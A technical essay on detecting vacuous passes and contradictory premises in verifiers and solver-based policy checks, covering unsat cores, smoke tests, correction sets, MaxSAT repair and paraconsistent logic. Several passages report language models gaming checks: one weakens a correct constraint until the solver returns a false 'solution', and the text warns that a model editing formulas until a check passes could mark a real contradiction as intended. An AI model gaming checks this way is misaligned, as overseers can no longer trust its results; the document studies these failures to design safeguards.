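Nobody can try every possible replacement for a part of a specification, but Kupferman and Vardi showed that it is enough to try the one that makes the specification hardest to satisfy. That replacement is "false" if the part has positive *polarity*, meaning it stands under an even number of negations, and "true" if it has negative polarity, meaning it stands under an odd number. If the system still passes, it would have passed with anything else in that place.

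Ball and Kupferman apply the test to the request example in *Vacuity in Testing*. "If p then q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", so the specification can be written as G(¬req ∨ F grant), where `req` is under one negation and `grant` is under none.

| Part | Polarity | Replacement | New specification | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `grant` | positive | false | G ¬req | No request ever occurs |
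| `req` | negative | true | G F grant | Grants keep coming, whether or not anyone asks |

The first new specification detects the disconnected request line. The second passes on a design that serves each device in turn regardless of the requests. The original specification is also vacuous for this design, in the sense that its success doesn't depend on the requests, but the design may be exactly what the engineer wanted.

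The test needs more care when a part occurs with both polarities. An example is "once the alarm is on, it stays on", or G(alarm → X alarm), where X means "at the next moment". If an engineer replaces both occurrences of `alarm` with true, or both with false, the result is true in every system, so every pass would count as vacuous. Armoni and colleagues replace the part with a new variable that can take any value at each moment, and call a pass vacuous only if the specification holds for all of these values. This adds one variable to the model checker's problem, and testing every part still takes about one run per part.

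Ball and Kupferman also apply the idea to ordinary testing, where a program runs on selected inputs only. If a test suite contains no requests, the request specification passes vacuously on that suite, which may mean only that the suite needs more tests. If no input can produce a request, the system or its specification needs review. Similarly, when a policy check passes a thousand small transfers, its rule about large ones passes vacuously.

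### Replacing the conclusion with "false"

An entailment check tests the statement "if the premises Γ are true, then the conclusion C is true". C has positive polarity in this statement, so its replacement is "false". The original query contains Γ and ¬C, and the new one contains Γ and ¬false. Since ¬false is "true", the solver tests the premises alone, and the check still passes exactly when they are inconsistent.

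For the bank's faulty transfer, replacing "the transfer is allowed" with "false" still produces "unsat", so the approval did not depend on the claim. This is the same query as the consistency test on the premises, but in this form it works in any tool that can attempt a proof, even one with no command for testing satisfiability.

Some users of such tools make a habit of it. Mellit (2024), in *Fermat Last theorem by omega*, started a discussion among Lean users with a one-line "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from the hypothesis 2 − n < 0. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction never goes below zero, so the hypothesis is impossible. Tyler Josephson replied that, when translating scientific derivations into logic, he had learned to change the conjecture to "1 = 0" before trying to prove the real one. If the prover immediately succeeded, he went back to his assumptions. Jon Eugster suggested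 automating this in Lean by switching the goal to False, running a strong automatic proof method, and raising an error if it succeeds.

Failing to prove False doesn't show that the premises are consistent, because a proof may exist that the prover didn't find. In a discussion started by Weisberger, users of the proof assistant Isabelle therefore combined two tools. They used Sledgehammer, which calls a range of automatic provers, to look for a proof of False from the assumptions, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples, to look for values that make the assumptions true. For the lemma "if x < 1, then False", the counterexample x = 0 shows that the assumption x < 1 is satisfiable.

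The polarity test goes further than a consistency test when the conclusion has parts of its own. Suppose the bank wants to confirm that its policy covers large transfers between a customer's own accounts:

```
rule 1:    amount > 1000 → needs_approval
rule 2:    own_accounts → ¬needs_approval
property:  (amount > 1000 ∧ own_accounts) → needs_approval
```

The property follows from rule 1, so the check passes. The two rules are satisfiable together, so a consistency test also passes. Replacing `needs_approval` with "false" in the property, but not in the rules, changes the property to mean that no large transfer between a customer's own accounts exists. The check still passes, because the two rules conflict for every such transfer. The bank has found the conflict before any customer encounters it, but only because somebody thought to write a property about this case.

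### What an unsatisfiable core can and cannot show

Running extra queries costs time. *An Efficiently Checkable, Proof-Based Formulation of Vacuity in Model Checking* (2004) proposed examining the proof that a model checker had already produced instead. SMT solvers offer something similar. After an "unsat" answer, a solver can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the formulas that is unsatisfiable by itself. The engineer gives each formula a name and asks for the core:

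```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const needs_approval Bool)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (! (=> (> amount 1000) needs_approval) :named rule))
(assert (! (= amount 1500) :named amount_fact))
(assert (! (not needs_approval) :named approval_fact))
(assert (! (not allowed) :named negated_claim))
(check-sat)        ; unsat
(get-unsat-core)   ; typically (rule amount_fact approval_fact)
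```

The core doesn't include `negated_claim`, so it consists only of premises. Since a core is unsatisfiable, these premises contradict each other. This inference is always correct.

The reverse inference fails. A core that includes the negated claim doesn't show that the premises are consistent, for two reasons. Solvers don't guarantee that their cores are minimal, so the negated claim may be in the core without being needed. And even a minimal core may be one of several. The passenger who was denied boarding in the airline example shows how misleading this can be:

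| Claim | A minimal core the solver could return |
|---|---|
| "Eligible for a refund" | the refund rule, "denied boarding", and the negated claim |
| "Not eligible for a refund" | the refusal rule, "the flight operated", "did not travel", and the negated claim |

Each core in the table includes the negated claim and is minimal, meaning that every formula in it is needed for the contradiction. A check that relied on cores could therefore approve both answers without a warning, and shrinking the cores wouldn't help. The two rules and the three facts form another minimal core, but the solver doesn't have to return it.

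An approval check should therefore still run the consistency test. The core is best treated as an additional warning that takes little computation. It may also be available when the consistency test is not, for example in records of past approvals that include the cores.

### How program verifiers use cores

Program verifiers, which prove that code meets its specification, routinely encounter inconsistent assumptions. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses unsatisfiable cores to find them. With the option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions`, it warns whenever it completes a proof without using the goal.

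*Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example of a function that searches a list for a number. The function has a specification but no code yet. Under the specification, it returns a position strictly between a given start and end. A caller passes 0 and 1 as the start and end, and because no whole number lies between them, Dafny can prove that the list [42, 43] contains 45 at the returned position. With the warning option on, Dafny also warns that this assertion was "proved using contradictory assumptions".

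The implementation splits formulas at "and", "or" and "if … then" and labels the pieces separately. If the core contains only the "if" part of a rule, that part is impossible and the rest of the rule is irrelevant. A related option reports assumptions that no proof used. In a policy check, the report might show that an approval never relied on the intended rule.

Dafny (2023), which introduced these options, estimated that they could add about 30% to verification time. Tomb and Joshi later measured four codebases with a total of 22,792 proof goals. The average time per query rose by between 20% and 73%, but the median changed by only −4% to 6%, so a small number of hard queries caused most of the increase. The number of failures also rose, from 6 to 28. Asking for a core changes the query slightly, so a solver that only just found a proof before may no longer find it. Both sources acknowledge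 that non-minimal cores can cause missed warnings, although Tomb and Joshi had not noticed problems from this in practice.

### Smoke tests and other direct tests

Other verifiers try to prove "false" at selected points in a program, a technique called *smoke testing*. If the proof succeeds, either the assumptions contradict each other or the code at that point is unreachable. *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson et al., 2024) describes the smoke tests in Frama-C/WP, a verifier for C programs. In one example, a function returns its input, x. Its specification requires x to be both below and above zero, and states that the result is 42. The verifier proves that the result is 42 because no x satisfies both requirements. With smoke tests on, it also proves "false" from the requirements and prints a warning.

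In another example, the verifier has a specification for an external function but not its code. The specification states that the function changes nothing in memory and that it increases a stored number by one. Because these claims contradict each other, every proof about what happens after a call to the function succeeds. The same risk arises if an AI agent's safety check uses the documented effects of an outside tool as premises.

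Frama-C runs smoke tests only at selected points, because testing every instruction would be slow and would repeat the same warning many times. In a run of simple assignments, for instance, one test at the beginning is enough. Blanchard and colleagues compare the method to testing because it does not guarantee finding every inconsistency. If the prover times out while trying to prove "false", the smoke test passes, whereas a consistency test that requires "sat" treats the same timeout as a reason to refuse.

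Tomb and Joshi could compare their method with smoke tests on only one of their four codebases, because the smoke tests in Boogie, the verifier underneath Dafny, failed on many of the others. On that codebase, smoke testing took about 30% longer and required three and a half times as much solver work. It produced 2,897 warnings, which was too many to sort through, while the method based on cores produced 78. Another implementation of smoke testing might do better.

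Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Its tutorial, Certora's *Vacuity*, warns that by default the verifier marks a rule as verified even if the rule's requirements contradict each other, as in "x > y and y > x". The user has to switch on a *sanity check*. According to Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks*, the basic mode looks for two faults:

- rules whose requirements exclude every case
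- invariants that are true in every conceivable state, not just in the states the program can reach

The advanced mode also checks for assertions that are always true or more complicated than necessary, and for requirements that aren't needed. An older page, Certora's *Common Pitfalls*, explains that the basic check proves each rule twice, so the running time could nearly double.

Sledgehammer used to report that a prover had derived "False" when the proof used only background facts and not the conjecture, which is the same criterion as a core without the negated claim. These reports were hard to interpret. When Hayes tried to prove a simple lemma about lattices, four provers found ordinary proofs and a fifth derived "False"; the accompanying message gave the cause as either inconsistent axioms or a bug in Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer translates problems into simpler logics, and some of its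 faster translations leave out type information, which can create contradictions that the original problem doesn't contain.

In February 2023, a change to Isabelle (2023) removed the report. The following month, *Two new experimental features in Sledgehammer* (Blanchette, 2023) announced a mode that adds the goal to the background facts and tries to derive False. In policy-check terms, this is the query M ∧ P ∧ C. The mode finds false conjectures such as "x − y + y = x" for natural numbers, which fails when y is larger than x. According to the manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), the contradiction sometimes lies in the background facts alone, for instance because of a flawed axiom or a false lemma accepted without proof. By default, the mode is off and the provers have 30 seconds per search.

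In their benchmark audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a Lean checker for vacuous theorems that examines a theorem's statement before anyone has written a proof. It tries to refute the hypotheses with two standard automatic methods, `omega` for linear arithmetic on whole numbers and `simp` for simplification. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say their static checkers take little compute, and a successful refutation comes with a proof that Lean can verify. But these two methods are fairly simple and will miss contradictions that take more advanced mathematics to derive.

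### Contradictions that belong in a proof

Some of these warnings flag good reasoning. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician assumes that N is the largest, observes that N + 1 is larger, and rejects the assumption. Until that last step, the assumptions are inconsistent on purpose. Careful programmers likewise write code for situations that should never arise.

Tomb and Joshi sorted the warnings from their four codebases by cause. These are the ones that involved contradictory assumptions:

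| Cause | Warnings |
|---|---|
| An inconsistency in Dafny's own background axioms | 69 |
| Parts of proofs or specifications that deal with impossible cases | 40 |
| Intentional proofs by contradiction | 31 |
| The statement "assume false", which developers use to skip a difficult proof | 17 |
| Run-time tests of facts that Dafny had already proved | 9 |
| Unreachable program code | 2 |

The most serious fault Tomb and Joshi found was the inconsistency in Dafny's axioms, which affected only one codebase and which the developers have since fixed. Proofs by contradiction account for almost a third of the warnings that the inconsistency did not cause. Tomb and Joshi think the developers could improve everything in the table except those proofs, but many of the improvements would only make the code tidier.

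In hardware verification, Beer and colleagues found a real problem behind every vacuous pass, but *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which users did not consider every vacuity a problem. The difference probably comes partly from the definitions, since later, broader ones also flag designs like the one that grants access in turn regardless of requests. Ben-David and colleagues returned to a narrower definition that extends antecedent failure to temporal logic. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a fault, and detecting it adds negligible running time. Certora likewise recommends starting with the basic mode, because some rules that the advanced mode flags are correct.

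Tools also let users mark the contradictions they intend. In Dafny, a developer adds the attribute `{:contradiction}` to an assertion to silence the warning. In Frama-C, the developer writes `assert \false` in the branch that should be unreachable. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a division function whose specification requires a positive divisor but whose code still has a branch for zero. The annotation suppresses the smoke test for that branch, and the verifier must also prove it. If someone later relaxes the requirement to allow zero, the proof fails. Dafny's attribute does not provide this check, because an assertion that no longer depends on a contradiction can pass with the attribute still in place.

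In the discussion that Mellit started, Mario Carneiro explained that a lemma with impossible hypotheses does little harm in the middle of a larger proof, because nobody can prove the hypotheses needed to use it. The danger is in the final theorem, because nobody has to prove its hypotheses.

The premises of a safety check, like the hypotheses of a final theorem, should be tested for consistency. They are supposed to describe a real policy and a real case, so they should all be true together. Temporary assumptions should be kept separate from the premises. For example, a language model might reason, "Suppose this transfer needed no approval. That would contradict the rule about large transfers, so it does need approval." The check should add the supposition only for the steps that depend on it and then remove it, because leaving it among the premises would make them inconsistent.

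If a check allows exemptions, the people who maintain the policy should write them. Otherwise, a language model that can edit the formulas and keeps trying until the check passes could mark a real contradiction as intended.

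## Locating and repairing the conflict

A consistency test shows that the premises contradict each other, but not which of them cause the contradiction. In a policy with a thousand rules, somebody needs a short list of the rules that might be causing it before deciding what to change.

### Conflicts and correction sets

Suppose a check has four premises, where *p* means "the transfer is large" and *q* means "approval is needed":

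| Name | Formula | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | p | The transfer is large | payment system |
| r2 | p → q | Large transfers need approval | policy |
| r3 | ¬q | This transfer needs no approval | a field on a form |
| r4 | ¬p | The transfer is not large | customer's message |

A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* is a set of formulas that cannot all be true together but becomes satisfiable if any one is removed. The example has two such subsets, {r1, r4} and {r1, r2, r3}. The set {r2, r3, r4} is satisfiable, because all three formulas are true of a small transfer that needs no approval.

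A *minimal correction set* is a set of formulas whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, and which contains no formula that could have stayed. The example has three:

| Remove | Keep | What the remaining premises describe |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2, r3, r4 | a small transfer that needs no approval |
| r2 and r4 | r1, r3 | a large transfer that needs no approval |
| r3 and r4 | r1, r2 | a large transfer that needs approval |

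A set of removed formulas is minimal if putting any one of them back would restore a conflict. The set {r2, r4} is therefore minimal, even though {r1} has fewer formulas.

Conflicts and correction sets determine each other. Removing a set of formulas restores consistency exactly when the set contains at least one formula from every conflict. Such a set is called a *hitting set*, and the minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. In the example, r1 belongs to both conflicts, so removing it is enough. Keeping r1 requires removing r4 to break {r1, r4}, and either r2 or r3 to break the other conflict.

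*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021) states that the relationship also holds in reverse. The minimal sets that hit {r1}, {r2, r4} and {r3, r4} are {r1, r4} and {r1, r2, r3}, which are the two conflicts again. *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) traces this duality back to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults, in which a correction set is a "minimal diagnosis".

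### Finding one conflict

The simplest algorithm removes each formula in turn and asks the solver whether the rest are still unsatisfiable. If they are, the formula stays out. If not, the formula goes back in. Here is a run on the example:

| Removed on trial | Formulas tested | Answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2, r3, r4 | sat | put r1 back |
| r2 | r1, r3, r4 | unsat | leave r2 out |
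| r3 | r1, r4 | unsat | leave r3 out |
| r4 | r1 | sat | put r4 back |

The result is {r1, r4}. For *m* formulas, the algorithm makes *m* solver calls after the one that revealed the contradiction. A single pass is enough because a formula needed for the contradiction in a larger set is still needed after other formulas are removed. The order in which the algorithm tests the formulas affects which conflict it finds, and working from r4 back to r1 gives {r1, r2, r3}.

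If a call returns "unknown", the program should put the formula back. The final set is then still unsatisfiable, though it may contain formulas that are unnecessary for the contradiction. Starting from the solver's unsatisfiable core instead of the whole policy usually avoids most of the calls.

QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004, discards whole blocks of formulas at a time, which helps when a large policy contains a small conflict. Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, proves that it works and describes how users can place formulas they assume to be correct in a "background", so that the algorithm looks for a conflict only among the others. With r2 in the background, it returns either {r1, r3} or {r1, r4}.

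Fixing one conflict may leave others. Deleting r2 resolves the conflict among r1, r2 and r3, but r1 and r4 still contradict each other, so the check has to test the premises for consistency again after every repair.

Listing all the conflicts in advance is often impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of formulas. Suppose a policy reaches a conclusion in 20 steps and states every step twice, once in the main text and once in an appendix. One fact starts the chain and another denies its conclusion. Each conflict contains both facts and one version of each step, so these 42 formulas produce 2²⁰ conflicts, or 1,048,576. The algorithm in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (Bendík, Černá and Beneš, 2017) therefore outputs conflicts one by one, so a user can stop it at any time. The policy has only 22 minimal correction sets: either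 of the two facts, or both versions of any one step.

### Removing the least total weight

When several corrections are possible, the standard way to choose among them is to formulate the problem as *weighted partial MaxSAT*. Each formula is either *hard*, meaning it must be satisfied, or *soft*, meaning it can be violated and has a weight. The solver looks for a truth assignment that satisfies all the hard formulas and minimizes the total weight of the violated soft ones. The violated formulas are the ones to remove.

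Suppose an engineer sets the weights by how reliable each source seems. r1 comes from the payment system, which is dependable, so it gets 4. r3 comes from the form field and gets 2, and r4 comes from the customer's message and gets 1. A language model extracted r2 from a badly scanned page with low reported confidence, so r2 also gets 1.

| Correction set | Cost if all weights are 1 | Cost with the reliability weights | The same, with r2 hard |
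|---|---|---|---|
| {r1} | **1** | 4 | 4 |
| {r2, r4} | 2 | **2** | not permitted |
| {r3, r4} | 2 | 3 | **3** |

With the reliability weights, the cheapest repair deletes the rule that large transfers need approval. If r2 is hard, the cheapest repair deletes r3 and r4, and the transfer needs approval. Z3 supports soft formulas through a command of its own, `assert-soft`, which is not part of standard SMT-LIB:

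```
(declare-const p Bool)
(declare-const q Bool)
(assert (=> p q))                 ; r2, hard
(assert-soft p :weight 4)         ; r1
(assert-soft (not q) :weight 2)   ; r3
(assert-soft (not p) :weight 1)   ; r4
(check-sat)                       ; sat
(get-model)                       ; p and q are both true
```

In a solver that accepts only soft formulas, a sufficiently large weight can make a formula act as a hard one, as *Learning to Solve Weighted Maximum Satisfiability with a Co-Training Architecture* (2025) notes. The weight must exceed the sum of all the soft weights, which is 7 here, so r2 would need a weight of at least 8.

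Language models can write such problems too. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) had models turn descriptions of 75 problems, such as job schedules with deadlines of differing importance, into programs that call a MaxSAT solver. In the best cases, more than 80% of the solutions passed an independent test that they were both permissible and optimal. Models that answered without a solver rarely produced even a permissible solution. But the solver's guarantee covers only the problem as the model wrote it, so if the model marks a mandatory rule as soft, the "optimal" solution may break that rule.

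### Why a repair is a safety decision

All three corrections make the premises consistent, so every later consistency test will pass whichever one is chosen, and a solver cannot distinguish the good repair from the bad ones. If the payment system's amount is correct, two of the corrections result in the bank sending a large transfer without approval.

The facts that trigger a protective rule need protection as well as the rule itself, at least when they come from a source the bank trusts. If r2 is hard and the other weights are equal, the lowest-weight repair removes r1. The rule stays in the policy, but the check now treats the transfer as small, so the rule no longer applies.

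Better weights don't fully solve this either, because a reliability weight measures how likely a formula is to be wrong, not how much harm removing it by mistake would cause. A rule against sending money to sanctioned organizations may matter in one transfer out of a million, so a repair program that learned its weights from past cases might give it almost no weight.

The formulas in the conflict are a good guide to who should decide:

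| Response | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Always, until someone has resolved the conflict; also when the solver times out |
| Ask the user | The conflict depends on something the user stated and could correct, such as r4 |
| Escalate to the owner of the rules | The conflict contains rules that contradict each other in a genuine case, as in the airline's refund policy |
| Protect some formulas from removal | Laws, hard limits, definitions and records from trusted systems, so that a program may repair only the rest |

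The user's answer should replace only the user's own statements. A customer may withdraw the claim that the transfer is small, but shouldn't be able to change the amount in the payment system or switch off the approval rule. In the example, withdrawing r4 leaves {r1, r2, r3}, and someone at the bank has to look at the form field.

If the protected formulas contradict each other, a MaxSAT solver returns "unsat", because removing unprotected formulas cannot resolve the contradiction. The check should then escalate, and must not loosen the protection automatically.

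AWS has a person review and accept proposed changes to the policy's own rules and variables on a separate screen. The reviewer should see the conflict and the effects of each correction as well as the new formula, because a description such as "This change lets large transfers through without approval" is much easier to judge than a deleted line of SMT-LIB.

### Letting a language model make the repair

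Several recent systems send the conflict back to the model that wrote the formulas. *VERUS-LM* (2025) treats inconsistent formulas as a sign of mistranslation and asks the model to revise them, using a minimal conflict as the explanation. Mistranslation is a reasonable first guess, but it is wrong when the source contradicts itself. The story about Hannah and the student jobs was already inconsistent in English, so the model could make its formulas consistent only by misrepresenting the story.

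*From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) measured how models respond to this situation, using 77 problems such as duty rosters and seating plans, 14 of which had no solution. The models translated each problem into formal constraints. When the constraints were unsatisfiable, one version of the system returned only the solver's message that it had found no solution, and another returned a minimal set of the model's constraints that conflicted.

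DeepSeek-V3.2 gave false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems when given the bare message, but to only one when given the conflict. In one problem, it had to color four points, all connected to each other, with three colors so that connected points differed. Given the bare message, the model weakened the correct constraint until the solver found a "solution" in which two connected points had the same color. Gemma 4 31B, the stronger of the two models, gave no false solutions under either version.

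Sarkar attributes the difference to listing the conflict. But the message that listed the conflict also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the problem was impossible, and the bare message did not. In the coloring problem, the conflict consisted of the single coloring constraint, so listing it can hardly have helped the model locate anything. The instruction, which allowed the model to report failure, may account for much of the improvement and is easy to include.

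*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses correction sets. Its system splits a model's answer into separate claims, sorts them by confidence, and keeps each claim that is consistent with the context and the claims already kept. The rejected claims go back to the model. Applied to r1, r2, r3 and r4 in that order, the method keeps r1 and r2 and rejects r3 and r4. Singh and colleagues call this an approximation. The rejected claims always form a minimal correction set, because each one contradicts formulas that were kept, but this set may not be the smallest or have the lowest total weight.

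GPT-OSS-120B averaged 74% accuracy over six benchmarks with this feedback, 67% when given only an unsatisfiable core, and 63% when told only that there was a contradiction. The core mattered less in Salla and colleagues' work on related questions, where repair without it made 88% of the groups of answers consistent, three percentage points fewer than repair with it.

In both systems, most repairs change the model's answers and leave the premises alone. *VERGE* even instructs the model not to weaken the premises. This is safer because withdrawing a claim leads at worst to a needless refusal. However, if the context itself is inconsistent, *VERGE* has the context's formulas rewritten before the first answer, which again requires a choice between r2 and r3.

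Rewriting also puts correct formulas at risk. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of repairing models' translations of problems into formulas, using four models and five benchmarks of logic, scheduling and planning problems. In the first, the model reviewed and rewrote its own work, which spoiled 1,006 of the 8,559 translations that had given the right answer (11.8%). The second, a system called DRAGO, uses fixed tests to find faults, including a test of whether the premises are consistent. It keeps a rewrite only if the rewrite has fewer faults and meets further conditions. DRAGO spoiled 110 of 8,528 translations (1.3%), and its accuracy was 8.7 percentage points higher on average.

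Some of these conditions guard against repair by weakening. In planning problems, for example, a rewrite must not reduce the number of goals. A policy check could similarly require that a repaired policy still block every case in a fixed set of forbidden transfers. This test would be useful because the main error DRAGO fails to detect is a missing constraint. Formulas that leave something out run without any error.

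A check that prevents a formula from being weakened also needs a consistency test. When *VERGE* revises a doubtful translation of a claim, it requires the new formula to entail the old one, so that the formula can only become stricter. But the formula `false` entails everything, so it would pass this check.

### Writing exceptions so that rules do not conflict

Many conflicts between a rule and its exception are avoidable. The most direct way to avoid them is to write the exception into the condition of the general rule. This fixed the airline's policy. The drawback is that every new exception means editing the general rule.

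Exceptions can also conflict with one another. Suppose the bank exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts from approval, but always requires approval for transfers from an account under a court order. The policy now needs *priorities*. A program can translate a ranked list into ordinary conditions by adding to each rule that no higher-ranked rule applies:

```
court_order → needs_approval
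(own_accounts ∧ ¬court_order) → ¬needs_approval
(large ∧ ¬own_accounts ∧ ¬court_order) → needs_approval
```

At most one of these rules applies to any transfer, so they can't contradict each other about approval. The ranking is a policy decision. It is sensible to put specific rules above general ones, and also to put newer rules above older ones, but these principles conflict when the general rule is newer. MaxSAT weights are a poor substitute for a ranking unless each weight exceeds the sum of all the lower ones, because otherwise several minor rules can together outweigh a major one.

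A third option is a logic with *default rules*, which hold unless there is evidence of an exception. In answer set programming, a language for such rules, the general rule looks like this:

```
needs_approval :- large, not own_accounts.
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not own_accounts` means that the program cannot derive `own_accounts`. A large transfer therefore needs approval when nothing is known about who owns the accounts. If someone adds the fact that the customer owns both accounts, the program no longer concludes that the transfer needs approval.

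The direction of the default matters for safety. The rule above leads to an approval step when data is missing, whereas `allowed :- not frozen` lets money leave a frozen account if the record of the freeze is missing.

Programs with default rules still need a consistency test. An answer set is a collection of conclusions that the program supports, and some programs, such as the single rule `approved :- not approved`, have none. A check that accepts whatever holds in every answer set will accept any conclusion from such a program.

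Locating the fault is also harder. The deletion algorithm relies on a property of classical logic, that adding premises never restores consistency, but adding the fact `approved` to that program gives it an answer set again. In *Reasoning About Strong Inconsistency in ASP*, Mencía and Marques-Silva (2020) instead work with sets of rules that remain inconsistent no matter what else from the program is added. Sarkar's system also uses answer set programming, but the deletion algorithm still works there because the system removes only constraints that rule out answer sets.

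### Accepting only what survives every repair

A check can also avoid choosing a repair. It considers every *maximal consistent subset* of the premises, meaning a consistent set to which no further premise can be added without a contradiction. These subsets are what remains after each minimal correction. The check accepts a conclusion only if it follows from all of them. In the example, this works out as follows:

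| Claim | From {r2, r3, r4} | From {r1, r3} | From {r1, r2} | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer is large | no | yes | yes | no |
| The transfer is not large | yes | no | no | no |
| Approval is needed | no | no | yes | no |
| Approval is not needed | yes | yes | no | no |
| Approval is needed only if the transfer is large | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The check no longer approves both a claim and its opposite. The contradiction about the transfer also doesn't affect unrelated claims. For example, if a fifth premise states that the customer is verified, that premise belongs to every maximal consistent subset, so it still passes. Accepting any claim that follows from at least one subset would be unsafe, because both "approval is needed" and "approval is not needed" would pass.

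This caution takes more computing time. A maximal consistent subset keeps one fact from each contradictory pair, so 20 unrelated pairs produce 1,048,576 such subsets. *Boosting MCSes Enumeration* reports that existing tools routinely compute one such subset, but that listing them all is considerably harder. The check can refuse a claim once it finds one subset from which the claim doesn't follow, but it can approve the claim only if it follows from every subset, so it should refuse if it runs out of time.

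The result also depends on how the translator divides the text into formulas. Suppose it combines r1 and r3 into one formula, "the transfer is large and needs no approval". The maximal consistent subsets are now that formula alone, and r2 with r4. "Approval is needed only if the transfer is large" no longer follows from both subsets, although the premises contain the same information as before. A team that uses this method should keep each fact and each rule as a separate formula, so that leaving out a bad entry doesn't also leave out a good one.

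## Paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not prove everything

Nearly every method so far keeps classical logic, so a contradiction that the tests miss still makes every claim pass. Another approach is to switch to a *paraconsistent logic*, in which a contradiction does not entail every conclusion. Many different logics fit this definition because it only rules out explosion. Using one doesn't commit anybody to *dialetheism*, the view that some contradictions are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats paraconsistency as a property of a logic's inferences and dialetheism as a view about truth. An engineer may use a paraconsistent logic just to keep the rest of the data usable when there is a mistake about one transfer.

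### Which step to give up

The short derivation of explosion goes from *p* to "*p* or *q*" by *addition*, and then from "*p* or *q*" and ¬*p* to *q* by *disjunctive syllogism*. Anyone who accepts both rules and allows them to be chained has to accept explosion. Most paraconsistent logicians keep addition and reject disjunctive syllogism, though their reasons differ.

| Logic | What it gives up | Reason |
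|---|---|---|
| Relevance logic (Anderson and Belnap) | disjunctive syllogism | The premises must have a connection with the conclusion |
| Logic of Paradox, or LP (Asenjo, Priest) | disjunctive syllogism | A statement may be both true and false |
| First-degree entailment, or FDE (Belnap, Dunn) | disjunctive syllogism | A statement may be both true and false, or neither |
| Da Costa's systems | disjunctive syllogism, except for statements marked as consistent | Classical logic should apply wherever nothing is wrong |
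| Discussive logic (Jaśkowski) | combining separate premises | People in a discussion can each be consistent and still disagree |

In relevance logics, "if A then B" can be a logical truth only if A and B share at least one symbol, which rules out "if *p* and not *p*, then *q*".

Newton da Costa, a Brazilian logician, wanted to stay closer to classical logic. Later work in this tradition writes ∘*p* to mean that *p* behaves consistently. The premises *p* and ¬*p* don't entail an arbitrary *q* on their own, but they do if ∘*p* is added, so explosion still holds for any statement assumed to be consistent.

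In Jaśkowski's logic, the separate premises *p* and ¬*p* don't entail *q*, but the single premise "*p* and not *p*" does. A translator that turns a whole paragraph into one formula could therefore bring explosion back.

### Four truth values

In 1977 Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for a computer that stores information from several sources and answers questions about it. For each statement, the computer keeps track of whether it has information that the statement is true, and whether it has information that the statement is false. This gives four values:

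| Value | Information that it is true? | Information that it is false? |
|---|---|---|
| true | yes | no |
| both | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no |
| false | no | yes |

On this reading, "both" describes the records, not the world. A payment system and a form field can easily contain conflicting information about whether a transfer needs approval, although only one of them is right.

Three rules, due to Michael Dunn, determine the values of longer statements:

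- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true.
- "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and false if at least one of them is false.
- "A or B" is true if at least one of them is true, and false if both are false.

The philosopher David Lewis points out in *Logic for Equivocators* that a classical logician would have to accept these rules too. The rules look long-winded only because a statement's truth no longer determines whether it is also false. They produce the following tables.

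| A | not A |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| both | both |
| neither | neither |
| false | true |

| A and B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **A both** | both | both | false | false |
| **A neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **A false** | false | false | false | false |

| A or B | B true | B both | B neither | B false |
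|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A true** | true | true | true | true |
| **A both** | true | both | true | both |
| **A neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **A false** | true | both | neither | false |

The odd entries combine "both" with "neither". If A is "both" and B is "neither", then "A and B" is false and not also true, because there is information that A is false but none that B is true. LP uses the same tables without "neither".

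In these logics, a statement counts as holding if its value is "true" or "both", since either value means there is information that the statement is true. These two values are called *designated*. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion has a designated value under every assignment of values in which all the premises do.

### What stops following

A single assignment shows both the benefit and the price. Let *p* be both and *q* be false:

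| Statement | Value | Designated? |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | both | yes |
| not *p* | both | yes |
| *p* or *q* | both | yes |
| not *p*, or *q* | both | yes |
| *q* | false | no |

Because *p* and "not *p*" can both hold while *q* doesn't, a contradiction no longer entails an unrelated statement. Disjunctive syllogism fails in the same case, because its premises, "*p* or *q*" and "not *p*", hold while its conclusion, *q*, doesn't.

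*Modus ponens*, the inference from *p* and "if *p* then *q*" to *q*, fails as well. Classical logic treats "if *p* then *q*" as short for "not *p*, or *q*", a reading called the *material conditional*. In the table, *p* and the material conditional both hold, but *q* doesn't.

Even an inference as natural as disjunctive syllogism can fail because of ambiguity, which Lewis considers the best way to make sense of a statement being both true and false. Suppose a language model has merged a customer's ledger balance of 1,200 and available balance of 900 into one symbol. "The balance is over 1,000" is then true of the ledger balance but false of the available balance. This makes both "the balance is over 1,000 or the customer has an overdraft" and "the balance is not over 1,000" true, but the first is true because of the ledger balance and the second because of the available balance. Concluding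 that the customer has an overdraft would mean switching from one balance to the other partway through the inference.

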